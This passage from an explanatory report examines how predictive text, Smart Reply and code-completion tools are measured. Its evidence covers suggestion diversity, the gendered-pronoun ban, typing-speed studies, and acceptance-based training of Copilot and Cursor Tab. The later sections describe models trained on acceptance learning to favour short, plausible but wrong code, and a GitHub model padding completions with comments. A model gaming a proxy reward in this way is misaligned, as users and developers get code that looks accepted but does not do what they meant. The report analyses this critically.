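When Google switched off the whole diversity component, the click rate fell by about 7.5% in relative terms (a rate of 20%, for example, would have fallen to 18.5%). This figure combines the effects of the one-per-intent rule and the rule about refusals. Kannan and colleagues also report that 45% of the suggestions people used came from the first position, 35% from the second and 20% from the third. Because the third position usually held the reply that differed from the others, they conclude that diversity was crucial.

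Clicks are also a proxy. The click rate falls if users who want to decline find no suggested refusal and type their own, but a hurried tap like Priya's still counts as a success. The team's most important measure of the whole system was also based on use. By 2016, Smart Reply was assisting with 10% of all replies sent from Inbox on phones. According to Miklós, the replies that users chose or ignored also helped improve future suggestions, so any misleading clicks could have influenced later suggestions.

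The trigger model also affects these figures. It selects messages that people are likely to answer from a phone, and the system is designed not to suggest replies to open-ended questions or messages on sensitive topics. A high rate of use on the remaining messages is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would handle a difficult one.

### Replies that people would not send

Robertson and colleagues studied unsuitable suggestions more directly. They interviewed 15 people at a large technology company and then had 259 crowd workers judge 132 pairs of short emails and replies. Most of the replies were suggestions from a large email provider in 2019, some slightly edited. The researchers chose the pairs to illustrate problems, so the results don't show how often unsuitable suggestions occur.

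The crowd workers rated replies with the wrong emotional tone, such as "That's too bad" in response to news of good health, as the least appropriate, below even rude ones. They also rated replies that didn't fit the question as less appropriate than unprofessional ones. The relationship with the recipient mattered only slightly. Participants would have sent 35.6% of replies unchanged to a supervisor and 39.6% to a parent.

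Smart Reply's repair guarantees a refusal, but that refusal may express the user's decision and still be something the user wouldn't send. Interviewees said that people don't usually decline without giving a reason, and that a bare "no" can seem cold. When crowd workers edited impolite replies, such as a plain "No" to someone asking whether they would be around, they added 6.9 words on average. Reasons for declining differ so much that a list of sentences many people have written is unlikely to contain the right explanation.

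Ratings alone would not have revealed participants' concern about replies that assumed someone's gender. For example, one test reply to an email saying "I'm going to go to the doctor's office" was "Let me know what he says." Such replies generally got good ratings, but participants raised the concern in more than 80 of the comments explaining their edits.

### Gendered pronouns in Smart Compose

Google had already faced this problem with Smart Compose, whose guesses about the gender of an investor and a nurse led the company to ban all suggestions with gendered pronouns. According to Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*, a 2018 Reuters report, a Google research scientist noticed the investor example that January. The team of about 15 engineers and designers tried several workarounds, but none was both free of bias and worth using.

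The ban on gendered pronouns affected fewer than 1% of cases where Smart Compose would have suggested something. Google also applied it to Smart Reply, and LinkedIn avoided gendered pronouns in its reply suggestions. Google's predictive features also excluded slurs, expletives, and mentions of business rivals and tragic events.

Paul Lambert, Gmail's product manager, justified the ban by saying that "not all 'screw ups' are equal". The threshold for autocorrect is based on the same reasoning, with more harmful mistakes requiring more certainty. But the ban applies however certain the prediction is. If someone writes "I am meeting my sister next week", the right pronoun is clear, but Smart Compose still can't suggest "her". The loss is small because the ban affects so few suggestions. The ban also leaves what the user has already written unchanged, unlike the iPhone's treatment of swiped phrases.

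### Suggestions from large language models

By 2026, Gmail had replaced or supplemented its short replies with text from Gemini, Google's large language models. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in January* lists personalised suggested replies among the tools that are now free for Gmail users, and HotHardware's *Billions Of Gmail Users Have A Decision To Make* (2026) describes them as a more context-sensitive update of Smart Reply. In February, Barnes (2026) announced in *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers* that Google was extending several new Gmail features to businesses. The older format survives in the new version of Outlook, which Microsoft says offers three short replies when a message needs only a brief answer.

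According to a Google help page, the Gemini replies match the tone and style of the user's past emails but may be inaccurate or inappropriate. Users can edit them before sending. The page doesn't explain how the system chooses which replies to offer, so outsiders can't tell whether it still enforces a variety of intents or guarantees a refusal.

Smart Compose already had a simple form of personalisation. Chen and colleagues blended the general model with a small one trained on the user's own sent emails:

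P(final) = α P(personal) + (1 − α) P(general)

In offline tests, the blended model worked best with α at 0.4. After "Will this work for sm", the general model suggested "all group?", while the blended model suggested "artcompose?" for a test account that presumably belonged to a team member. Personalisation raised the click rate by about 6% in relative terms.

Matching a person's style is easier than knowing their answer. A user's old emails may show that they write "No worries!" to friends, but not whether they are free on Thursday. Robertson and colleagues also warn that a system trained only on a person's past messages may miss how their writing varies by recipient. Google has cited a survey in support of its approach, saying that 85% of the users it surveyed find AI in Gmail most helpful when it draws on their own content (quoted in Munis, 2026, *Google takes first steps toward an AI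 product*). The survey asked for opinions, so it doesn't show whether the suggested replies match what users mean.

Language models avoid some of Smart Reply's limits because they don't need a fixed list of replies. They can write a specific answer, or decline and explain why. *EnronSR*, a benchmark based on emails from the energy company Enron, compares human replies, Smart Reply's suggestions and language-model replies to the same messages. It finds that language models could come closer than Smart Reply to human behaviour in deciding when to offer a reply.

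A longer reply gives the system more to get wrong. If the user's reason for declining isn't in the model's input, the model has to leave it out or make one up. If replies don't come from a fixed list, human raters also can't check them all in advance.

An email app can get the missing information by asking the user for it. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) found in *Content-Driven Local Response* that the mobile apps of Gmail, Outlook and Superhuman shared a design in which the user types an instruction, checks the generated draft and then accepts it. An instruction such as "decline, no childcare" supplies the information that Smart Reply lacked. But a pop-up hides the incoming email, so the user has to check the draft from memory.

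However, users can find it hard to state their intended meaning. Yao, Yang and colleagues (*PersonaMail*, 2026) watched eight people write difficult emails with existing AI tools. Some described the tone in only one word, such as "polite", and the model interpreted it differently than they had. Others wrote long instructions but still left out important context. One person mentioned a "best friend" without explaining the history that made the message delicate. Participants often worked out what they wanted only by reacting to drafts. Yao and colleagues then built a tool that prompts users to consider factors such as the relationship before writing. In a test with 16 people, its drafts averaged 5.81 out of 7 for quality, compared with 4.31 for a standard language-model interface.

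Zindulka and colleagues instead had users tap a sentence in the incoming email and answer that sentence alone. Their first prototype always generated two positive, two negative and two neutral answers, and showed one positive and one negative answer first where possible. Like Google almost a decade earlier, they used a fixed rule to enforce a variety of intents.

In a trial, 17 participants typed nothing to refine nearly 80% of the suggestions they used, and they wrote 30% of their emails entirely from unedited suggestions. The app generated fictional incoming emails, so accepting an invitation did not commit a participant to attend. These figures show that participants found the suggestions convenient, but they are weak evidence that participants would have answered real emails the same way.

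## Whether better word prediction saves the user time

A keyboard that predicts words more accurately doesn't necessarily save the user more time. In several typing studies, people who used word suggestions pressed fewer keys but typed no faster, or even more slowly. The usual scores for predictive text don't show this, because they measure the predictions and leave out the time people spend dealing with them.

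### What the usual scores leave out

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text that someone has already written. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity may not change the suggestions a user sees. If a model raises the probability of the right word from 0.001 to 0.01, its perplexity falls, but a keyboard that shows three suggestions will still omit that word if three others rank higher.

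Top-three accuracy is the share of cases where the intended word is among the three in the suggestion bar. It doesn't measure how early the word appears. If "childcare" first appears after the user has typed "childcar", it can count as a success even though it saves only one letter. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* (Li and Feit, 2026) uses a similar measure, which counts a word if the correct suggestion appears at any point before the user finishes typing it. It reports 45% to 80% for commercial keyboards.

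Keystroke savings do take timing into account. Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021), in *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption of Word* *Suggestions*, define them as

keystroke savings = key presses avoided / characters in the text

Keystroke savings are the percentage of characters that suggestions save the user from typing. "The rationale behind the decision" has 34 characters, including a space after each word, so if suggestions make 17 of them unnecessary, the savings are 50%. Researchers often calculate the highest possible savings by simulating a typist who makes no errors and takes the right word as soon as it appears. Roy and colleagues did this for the suggestions built into Apple's Mac software and got 55% with one suggestion shown and 69% with three. Real typists save far less. The phone users in the recordings Li and Feit worked with saved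 an average of 14%.

Even the savings that people achieve are in key presses, not time. Roy and colleagues don't count the tap that accepts a suggestion, and earlier research cited by Li and Feit found that picking a suggestion can take up to three times as long as an ordinary key press.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

The time a user can expect to gain from seeing a suggestion is

gain = p·s − q·e − c

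p is the probability that the user accepts a correct suggestion, and s is the time this saves. q is the probability that the user accepts a wrong one, and e is the time it takes to repair. The last term, c, is the time the user spends looking at and judging the suggestion, whether or not they accept it. If time is all that matters, a system should show a suggestion only when the gain is positive.

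Suppose p is 0.5, s is 1.2 seconds and c is 0.3 seconds (all values here are invented). If the user never accepts a wrong suggestion, each suggestion saves an average of 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.3 seconds. If they accept a wrong one 10% of the time (q = 0.1) and need 4 seconds to repair it, each suggestion loses an average of 0.1 seconds. With these values, suggestions lose time overall once q exceeds 7.5%.

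The formula implies that the probability threshold for showing a suggestion should depend on how much typing time the suggestion would save, but many products use a fixed threshold. If users never accept wrong suggestions, the gain is positive when p is greater than c/s. A long word that saves 1.2 seconds is then worth showing at any probability above 0.25, while a short one that saves 0.4 seconds needs a probability above 0.75. Smart Reply also withholds suggestions in some cases, but it bases this on a prediction of whether the user will answer the email.

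The acceptance rate is p + q, so a wrong tap like Priya's counts as a success. Typing tests can also miss her mistake, because she spends no time repairing it. The formula could include the harm by adding a much larger penalty for errors that reach the recipient, but nobody can measure that penalty by timing key presses.

### Typing speed with and without suggestions

Quinn and Zhai (2016), in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, had people copy text on a phone keyboard that showed suggestions always, never, or only when their probability exceeded a threshold. Showing more suggestions reduced key presses, and participants preferred it, but on average they took longer to enter the text. According to Roy and colleagues, the experiment prevented typing errors, so suggestions could not save time by correcting them.

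Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020), in *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed and Errors*, recruited 170 people online and analysed data from 150 of them. Each participant copied 30 short phrases on their own phone. The researchers replaced the phone's autocorrect and suggestion bar with their own so that they could record when these failed and how people responded. The intended word appeared in the bar 94% of the time, but participants picked only about two suggestions for every three phrases.

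Alharbi and colleagues found that participants typed phrases more slowly when they used suggestions. Words picked from the suggestions took 7.07 seconds on average, compared with 4.98 seconds for words overall, and the researchers conclude that typing a word is faster than picking it. This comparison is weak, because people mostly picked longer words and slower typists may have picked more often. The 4.98-second average is also hard to reconcile with the participants' average speed of 33 words per minute, at which a five-character word takes about 1.8 seconds.

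In the same study, participants paused for 0.97 seconds before picking a suggestion, long enough to type about 2.7 characters at the average speed. The average pick inserted 5.2 characters, which would have taken about 1.9 seconds to type. A pick by itself therefore seems to have saved almost a second.

Time spent looking at suggestions without picking one could easily cancel out this saving. In the recordings that Li and Feit used, which include eye movements, people picked a suggestion for 18% of words and looked at the list without picking anything for 38%. That is about two unsuccessful looks for every pick. If each unsuccessful look takes 0.4 seconds, enough for the eyes to move to the list and back, the saving shrinks to about 0.1 seconds. This estimate is rough because it combines data from different groups of people and different keyboards.

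Repairs added little time in this experiment. Participants went back to change only 48 of the 2,956 words they picked, and each change took 8 seconds on average. But they had the correct phrase in front of them. People who are still deciding what to write may find it harder to spot a wrong suggestion.

*How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019), the largest study of phone typing, compares people who used different typing aids. In it, 37,370 volunteers each copied 15 sentences on a typing-test website. The table shows average speeds in words per minute for three of the groups, along with a subsample of 1,475 people chosen to match the US population more closely.

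| Aids used | All participants | US subsample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 42.6 |
| Autocorrect only | 43.4 | 46.1 |
| Word suggestions only | 32.8 | 35.4 |

In the US subsample, typing speed with autocorrect or with word suggestions did not differ significantly from typing speed with no aid. Across all participants, people who had a larger share of their words autocorrected tended to type faster (r = +0.24), while those who picked a larger share from suggestions tended to type more slowly (r = −0.18).

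Aalto University's *smartphone typing speeds catching up with keyboards*, a press release about the study, describes autocorrect as a clear benefit and word prediction as no benefit. The data don't establish this, because participants chose their own typing aids. Slow typists have more to gain from suggestions, so people may use them because they type slowly. The recordings in Li and Feit's paper fit this explanation. People picked suggestions for 23% of words when typing with one finger, at 36.5 words per minute, and for 13% when typing with two thumbs, at 48.7 words per minute.

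Palin and colleagues also had to infer which aid someone had used from changes in the text. They checked their method on 15 people, and about 30% of the events it classified as picked suggestions were something else, mostly ordinary key presses. Such mistakes make differences between the groups harder to see.

Roy and colleagues avoided self-selection by controlling how good the suggestions were. They divided 36 people into three groups with similar typing speeds and set the highest possible keystroke savings at 10%, 50% or 90%. Everyone copied phrases on a computer, a tablet and a phone held in one hand. The average speed across devices rose from 38.2 words per minute in the 10% group to 50.4 in the 90% group. No other difference between groups was significant, and very accurate suggestions improved speed on the tablet and phone but not on the computer. The benefit appeared only at an accuracy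 well above the 69% they had measured for Apple's software.

Better suggestions also helped fast typists less. At all three levels of accuracy, faster typists saved fewer keystrokes, although they had the same opportunities to save them. In the 90% group, participants saved 62% of keystrokes on the phone but only 15% on the computer, where people typed more than twice as fast.

Some studies found a slowdown, but Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) found that suggestions helped people write image captions faster. The benefit again diminished for faster typists. One possible reason for the different result is that people composing their own text already pause to think, so looking at a suggestion may delay them less than it would in a copying test.

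Whether suggestions save time also depends on the user's strategy. The Conversation's *Do you use predictive text?* describes a 2021 simulation by Kristensson and Müllners in which suggestions raised typing speed by at most two words per minute and could lower it by as many as eight. The result depended partly on how many letters a typist enters before giving up on the suggestions, and the researchers had no data on this.

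### More accurate suggestions and more failed looks

Improving accuracy can increase the time people waste on suggestions, because accuracy also affects how often they look at them. Li and Feit studied this with simulated typists. Each typist is a program that chooses where to look and what to do with its finger every 50 milliseconds. It learns by trial and error to maximise a reward for typing accurately and quickly, plus a bonus for picking a suggestion. The bonus represents the satisfaction that some people get from using suggestions even when doing so saves no time.

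Li and Feit adjusted the typing simulation until it behaved much like real phone users in recordings. The simulated typists picked suggestions for 19% of words and looked at suggestions without picking one for 41%, close to the 18% and 38% for real users. The simulated typists typed 38.4 words per minute, compared with 42.7 for real users.

The researchers then varied the accuracy of the suggestions from 20% to 80% and let the simulated typists adapt. At every accuracy level, the correct word, if it appeared at all, did so after the typist had entered about 54% of its letters. As accuracy rose, the typists picked more suggestions but also had more failed looks. At 80% accuracy, failed looks jumped and typing speed fell. At 100% accuracy, failed looks became rare and typing speed clearly improved.

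More accurate suggestions can lead to more failed looks, because the typist checks them more often. Suppose that with a poor keyboard, a typist checks the suggestions for 30 words out of 100, and 20% of these looks succeed. That makes 6 successes and 24 failures. With a better keyboard, 40% of looks succeed, so the typist checks 60 words and gets 24 successes and 36 failures. The success rate has doubled, but there are 12 more failures. If the suggestions were perfectly accurate, the typist could be sure that the right word would appear.

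Li and Feit recommend an accuracy of 60% to 70% unless developers can get well beyond 80%. Their recommendation is a hypothesis to test with people, since no human typed on these keyboards and each result comes from only four simulated typists. The bonus for picking suggestions also encourages the program to use them when they don't save time, which may account for part of the slowdown at 80%. The simulation included no level between 80% and 100%, so it doesn't show how accurate a keyboard has to be before speed rises again.

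Other changes in the simulation raised typing speed without requiring better predictions. Listing longer words first gave 39.9 words per minute, compared with 36.3 when shorter words came first, although overall accuracy was nearly the same. Longer words increase s in the formula. Moving the top suggestion from the list into the text field raised speed from 38.4 to 42.3 words per minute, because the typists moved their eyes less often. A shortcut that made accepting that suggestion as fast as an ordinary key press raised speed further, to 45.1.

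### Waiting for another letter

A system that shows a suggestion whenever the expected gain is positive is greedy about timing, because it doesn't account for the time it might save by waiting for the user to type another letter. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) compares this approach with one that plans ahead. The paper scores each suggestion by the typing time it saves minus the time it takes to read, much like the formula above but without a term for wrong acceptances.

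Suppose a user has typed "th" and is equally likely to want "this" or "they". The next letter will show which. Let typing one letter take one unit of time, and suppose that looking at a suggestion takes 0.1 units plus 0.4 for each letter it would add (0.1 and 0.4 are again invented numbers).

- If the system suggests a word now, it proposes two more letters, which take 0.9 units to look at. A correct suggestion gains 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9, for an average gain of 0.1. The greedy system therefore shows it.
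- After a wrong suggestion, the system can still offer the right word one letter later, for a gain of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With this second chance, suggesting now is worth 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × (−0.9 + 0.5) = 0.35 on average.
- If the system waits for the third letter, it always offers the right word and gains 0.5. Waiting is better.

The advantage of planning ahead was small even in theory. Chitnis and colleagues calculated both strategies for 500 likely words and found that they differed in at most about 2% of situations. They differed most often when the penalty for looking was high, at 0.3 to 0.4 units per letter.

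The delays measured in this study were much shorter. Nine people typed 42 sentences on a computer keyboard, with and without a single suggestion displayed directly after their text. A correct suggestion delayed the next key press by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50, and longer suggestions didn't cause significantly longer delays. Users were probably already looking where the suggestion appeared, so these figures don't apply to a separate suggestion bar on a phone.

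When suggestions take this little of the user's time, the best fixed threshold in Chitnis and colleagues' simulations was zero, which means always showing the top suggestion. But the simulated user accepted every correct suggestion and never a wrong one, so it never had to undo a mistake. Chitnis and colleagues point out that real users don't want suggestions all the time, and they recommend that future research stop pursuing speed alone.

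### Effort and autocorrect

Speed matters less to someone who finds every key press tiring or painful. A suggestion that replaces six key presses with one tap may be worth using even if it takes slightly longer. This may also help explain why Quinn and Zhai's participants preferred the version that slowed them down. People who write with communication aids have an even stronger reason to save key presses.

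Word suggestions don't always speed up typing, even for people who type slowly. Roy and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which people with spinal cord injuries typed more slowly with suggestions, even when they used a stick held in the mouth. They also describe a later study that compared two prediction systems for people with special needs. The more advanced system significantly improved speed, and its users achieved 93.6% of the possible keystroke savings, compared with 78.2% for the basic system. Better prediction can therefore increase both the possible savings and the share of them that people achieve.

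Suggestions can also help people decide what to write. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition Behaviour*, found that offering several phrases at once helped people come up with ideas but made writing less efficient. Non-native English speakers benefited more from additional suggestions. For someone searching for the right phrase, the time spent reading suggestions may be part of the work of writing.

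Autocorrect can affect speed differently from word suggestions because the user doesn't have to look at a list and choose. In the formula, c is close to zero until the user notices a wrong correction. Users can also type faster and less carefully if they trust autocorrect. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people typed faster and made more mistakes as autocorrect became more accurate. In Alharbi and Stuerzlinger's small study of frustration, participants typed fastest when autocorrect never failed, and spent less time checking the finished phrase when it failed 0% or 10% of the time.

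In their 2020 experiment, Alharbi and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between phrases with and without autocorrections. Autocorrect may still have saved time, because it only acted when someone had made a mistake, and the same phrases might have taken longer if participants had corrected every mistake themselves.

Of the 1,238 autocorrections in that experiment, 93% were right. Repairing a wrong one took 5.5 seconds on average, but in 36% of cases participants didn't notice the wrong word or didn't bother to fix it. Most of the wrong corrections involved names of people or companies. Leaving a wrong name in place took the typist no time, so the measured speed did not reflect the error.

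## Code completion judged and trained by acceptance

Typing tests can miss errors that nobody corrects. Code completion provides more evidence, because the editor can record whether a programmer later edits or deletes an accepted suggestion, and software tests can show whether the finished program works. Researchers can therefore compare the acceptance rate (the share of displayed suggestions that users accept) with these later outcomes.

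In an invented example, Sam wants to email a discount to customers who haven't ordered anything for 90 days. He types the function name `inactive_customers`, and the editor suggests code that finds customers who haven't logged in for 90 days. The code runs without errors and fits the function's name. If Sam accepts it, customers who log in every week but no longer buy anything won't get the discount.

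### From a pause in typing to code that stays

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, followed suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a tool that proposes code as a programmer types. Each suggestion goes through these steps:

1. Simple rules check whether the cursor is in a sensible place for a suggestion. The middle of a word is not, for example.
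2. The editor sends nearby code to a language model. Further rules determine how much of the model's output to display, if any.
3. The programmer accepts the suggestion or rejects it, usually by typing something else.
4. Copilot checks accepted code after 30 seconds and after 2, 5 and 10 minutes to see how much of it is still there.

The table shows averages over four weeks in early 2022 for 2,047 users.

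| Event | Average per user | Share of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity for a suggestion | 13,085 | |
| Suggestion shown | 1,872 | |
| Suggestion accepted | 504 | 100% |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 | 65% |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 | 48% |
| Unchanged or lightly edited after 10 minutes | 382 | 76% |

Users accepted about 27% of the suggestions they saw. They heavily edited or deleted about a quarter of the accepted code within ten minutes.

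Code that stays in the file can still be wrong. Sam's login function would remain there until someone noticed the mistake. An edit also doesn't show that a suggestion was useless. If Sam replaces the login date with the order date, the rest of the function has still saved him some typing.

### Acceptance and perceived productivity

Ziegler and colleagues also asked these users how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot." Of all the usage measures they tested, the acceptance rate correlated best with the average answer, at r = 0.24. This weak correlation accounts for about 6% of the variation between users. The share of accepted suggestions that remained unchanged after ten minutes did not correlate with the answers.

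This surprised the researchers, who had expected retention to add information. They suggest that a rough draft that the programmer reworks can be more useful than a correct but obvious line. Another possibility is that people who like Copilot accept more of its suggestions and rate themselves as more productive. The survey can't separate these explanations, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that feeling productive isn't the same as being productive.

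They also warn against using acceptance as the only target. Suppose users accept 30 of 100 suggestions (an invented figure). If the developers split each suggestion in half and show the second half only after the user accepts the first, users will accept 60 pieces and reject 70. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 46%, but users get the same code and press the key twice as often to accept it.

### Accepting first and checking later

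A programmer who accepts a suggestion may not have checked it yet. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues had 21 programmers solve short tasks with Copilot, then watch recordings of their sessions and label what they had been doing at each moment. Participants spent 22.4% of their time checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code.

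Participants sometimes accepted a suggestion to check it. Copilot displays suggestions in grey, and accepted code has coloured highlighting, which makes it easier to read. Copilot may also suggest a function one line at a time, so the programmer can't judge one line before seeing the next. Participants edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they checked first.

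Accepting suggestions before checking them inflates the acceptance rate and makes checking look faster than it is. For suggestions that participants put off checking, the average checking time was 3.25 seconds counting only the time before acceptance, and 15.21 seconds including later checks. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how many accepted suggestions are still in the code after some period, such as ten minutes.

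Their advice is compatible with the weak survey result for retention, because Ziegler and colleagues were predicting how productive people felt, while Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues were measuring how much time suggestions take up. Neither study compared Copilot users with people working without it, so neither can show whether the time spent checking was worthwhile.

### Acceptance, benchmark scores and time per task

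Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, made this comparison with 243 participants, most of them students. Each had 35 minutes to solve as many programming tasks as possible, either alone or with one of seven language models. Some models completed code in the editor and others answered questions in a chat window. The models received the task description only if the participant typed it in, so they had to infer the participant's goal. Hidden tests checked whether the code achieved that goal.

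The table shows acceptance rates for completion. The times combine each model's completion and chat versions and are relative to working alone, which took an average of 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Completions accepted | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | +10 seconds |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | −64 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | −78 seconds |

Participants accepted the fewest suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and rated it the least helpful, but they finished tasks faster with it than with CodeLlama-7b. A developer choosing between these two models by acceptance rate would have picked the one that participants worked more slowly with. Retention was a better indicator here, since accepted code from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 was still in place after a minute more often than accepted code from CodeLlama-7b.

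The evidence for this mismatch is limited. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), and only participants using GPT-3.5 were significantly faster than those with no assistance. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed. The clearest comparison is in chat, where participants finished tasks 22.8% faster with the larger CodeLlama model than with the smaller one.

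Participants' comments suggest that they disliked CodeLlama-34b because its completions lacked context. Of those who suggested improvements, 54% mentioned this problem, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some suggestions ignored the existing code or were in the wrong programming language. Participants were also 3 to 10 times more likely to accept a suggestion they had requested than one that appeared automatically.

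Participants generally worked faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, but the gains in speed were not proportional to the gains in score. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than the chat version of CodeLlama-7b. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but participants were only 8.3% faster with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because HumanEval gives the model a complete description of the task, it doesn't test whether the model can work out what someone like Sam wants.

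### Other measurements of time saved

Other controlled studies have found different time savings from code completion. In an experiment by GitHub, 95 programmers wrote a web server, and those with Copilot took 55.8% less time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues also cite a Google study of an internal tool, which found a 6% reduction in the time for each round of coding. They contrast both results with a study of 24 people that found no significant improvement, although participants clearly preferred Copilot.

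*Vibe Coding*, a review published in August 2026, traces how the GitHub figure became the most frequently repeated number in its collection, although it came from a single exercise of about two hours. According to the review, every later study that measured a broader population found a smaller gain. It also notes that by 2024, people generally expected individual gains even as organisations were delivering software more slowly and less reliably. That decline could have many causes besides AI tools.

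These results don't apply directly to coding agents, which carry out a whole task and may edit many files before the programmer sees the changes. Accepting a completion usually means approving a few lines. If an agent wrote Sam's entire discount campaign, he would approve the choice of login date over order date at the same time as many other decisions.

### Acceptance as a training reward

A company can use acceptance to train a model as well as to measure a finished system, which makes any gap between acceptance and usefulness more serious. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the code editor Cursor uses acceptance to train Tab, its completion system, which handles over 400 million requests a day.

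They wanted to reduce the number of unwanted suggestions. Sometimes the code so far doesn't reveal what the programmer will do next, and even a perfect model should then suggest nothing. One solution is a separate filter. A programmer who examined Copilot in 2022 found that it calculated a score from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and displayed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the completion model itself to learn when to stay silent, using rewards like these:

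- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion is better than showing nothing when p, the probability that the user accepts it, is above 0.25. In general, if the reward is a for an accepted suggestion and −b for a rejected one, the threshold is b / (a + b). Here the developers choose the threshold they want and set the rewards to match, whereas the time-based rule for word suggestions derives its threshold from measured time savings and delays.

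The reward also affects what the model suggests. A short, safe line with a 90% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.65, while a whole function with a 50% chance gets 0.25, even if the function would save far more work. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of moving to another place in the code and making more suggestions there. Cursor's account does not include the full formula.

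Training uses a policy gradient, a method that makes actions with high rewards more probable and actions with low rewards less probable. The average reward J changes with the model's parameters θ according to

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π is the probability the model gives to that action, and R is the reward. The formula requires examples from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a version to users, records what they accept, updates the model and releases it again. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

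The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users previously accepted 30 of 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. This 30% drop in rejected suggestions is an improvement if each unwanted suggestion interrupts users' work.

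### Plausible code that does the wrong thing

The reward in Cursor's example depends only on whether the user accepts the suggestion. Suppose users in Sam's position accept the login version 60% of the time, because it is short and looks right, and the correct version only 50% of the time, because it looks up each customer's orders and takes longer to read. The average reward is then 0.35 for the login version and 0.25 for the correct one, so training makes the wrong suggestion more likely.

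In principle, the developers could subtract a penalty d whenever accepted code turns out to be wrong. The login version would then earn 0.35 − 0.6d, and any penalty above about 0.17 would make the correct version the better choice. But the training system would need data showing that the code was wrong. Sam might discover the mistake weeks later, when a customer complains, while Cursor updates its model within hours. Jackson and colleagues don't report how much accepted code survived or whether it worked.

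According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also tracks how many characters users accept and keep. A newer model raised this figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

Other rewards can go wrong too. An early version of GitHub's newer model learned to write overly long completions padded with comments, which are notes that don't affect how the program runs. GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments. Before releasing a model, GitHub also inserts the model's suggestions into existing projects and runs the projects' tests. These tests can catch code that fails, but they would catch Sam's mistake only if one of them included a customer who logs in without ordering.

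### Completing only the predictable part

Most of Sam's function involves no real decision. Any version has to go through the list of customers and keep those that meet some condition. The important choice is between logins and orders, and the system could stop there and let him make it. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, propose a training method called Empower that aims to do this without any record of what users accept:

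1. Take an existing program and cut it off at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate the probability of each token that actually comes next.
3. Find the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to produce that stretch and then stop.

As a formula, the length of the stretch is

i* = max { i : −log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η }

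where η sets the threshold at a probability of 2^−η. At η = 0.32, the value in the main simulations, the threshold is about 0.8. Suppose Sam has typed `return [c for c in`, and the model gives "customers" a probability of 0.97, "if" 0.95, "c" 0.97 and the dot after it 0.99. These have a combined probability of 0.88. If the next token is the login date, at 0.5, the total falls to 0.44. The training example therefore ends at the dot, just before the choice that matters.

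The name of the method comes from empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens later. For a programmer, it is the mutual information between the next token they write and the future text, given the text so far. This can never exceed the uncertainty about the next token:

I(next token; future text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far)

If the next token is almost certain, writing it gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant can write it for them. But some choices may be hard to predict and still make no difference to the program, such as whether to name a counter "i" or "j", and Empower would stop there too. The probabilities also describe programmers in general, so if 95% of similar programs used the login date, the assistant would probably fill it in, and Sam would have the same problem as the keyboard user whose "tour"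 became "your".

Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with a language model playing the programmer. The simulated programmer knew the problem and could accept or reject suggestions, while the assistant saw only the code. The table shows results on 554 competition problems with Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant and a larger Llama model as the programmer.

| Assistant | Suggestions accepted | Problems solved |
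|---|---|---|
| Empower | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Original model, at most 10 tokens | 53.7% | 15.6% |
| Original model, no limit | 29.7% | 17.0% |

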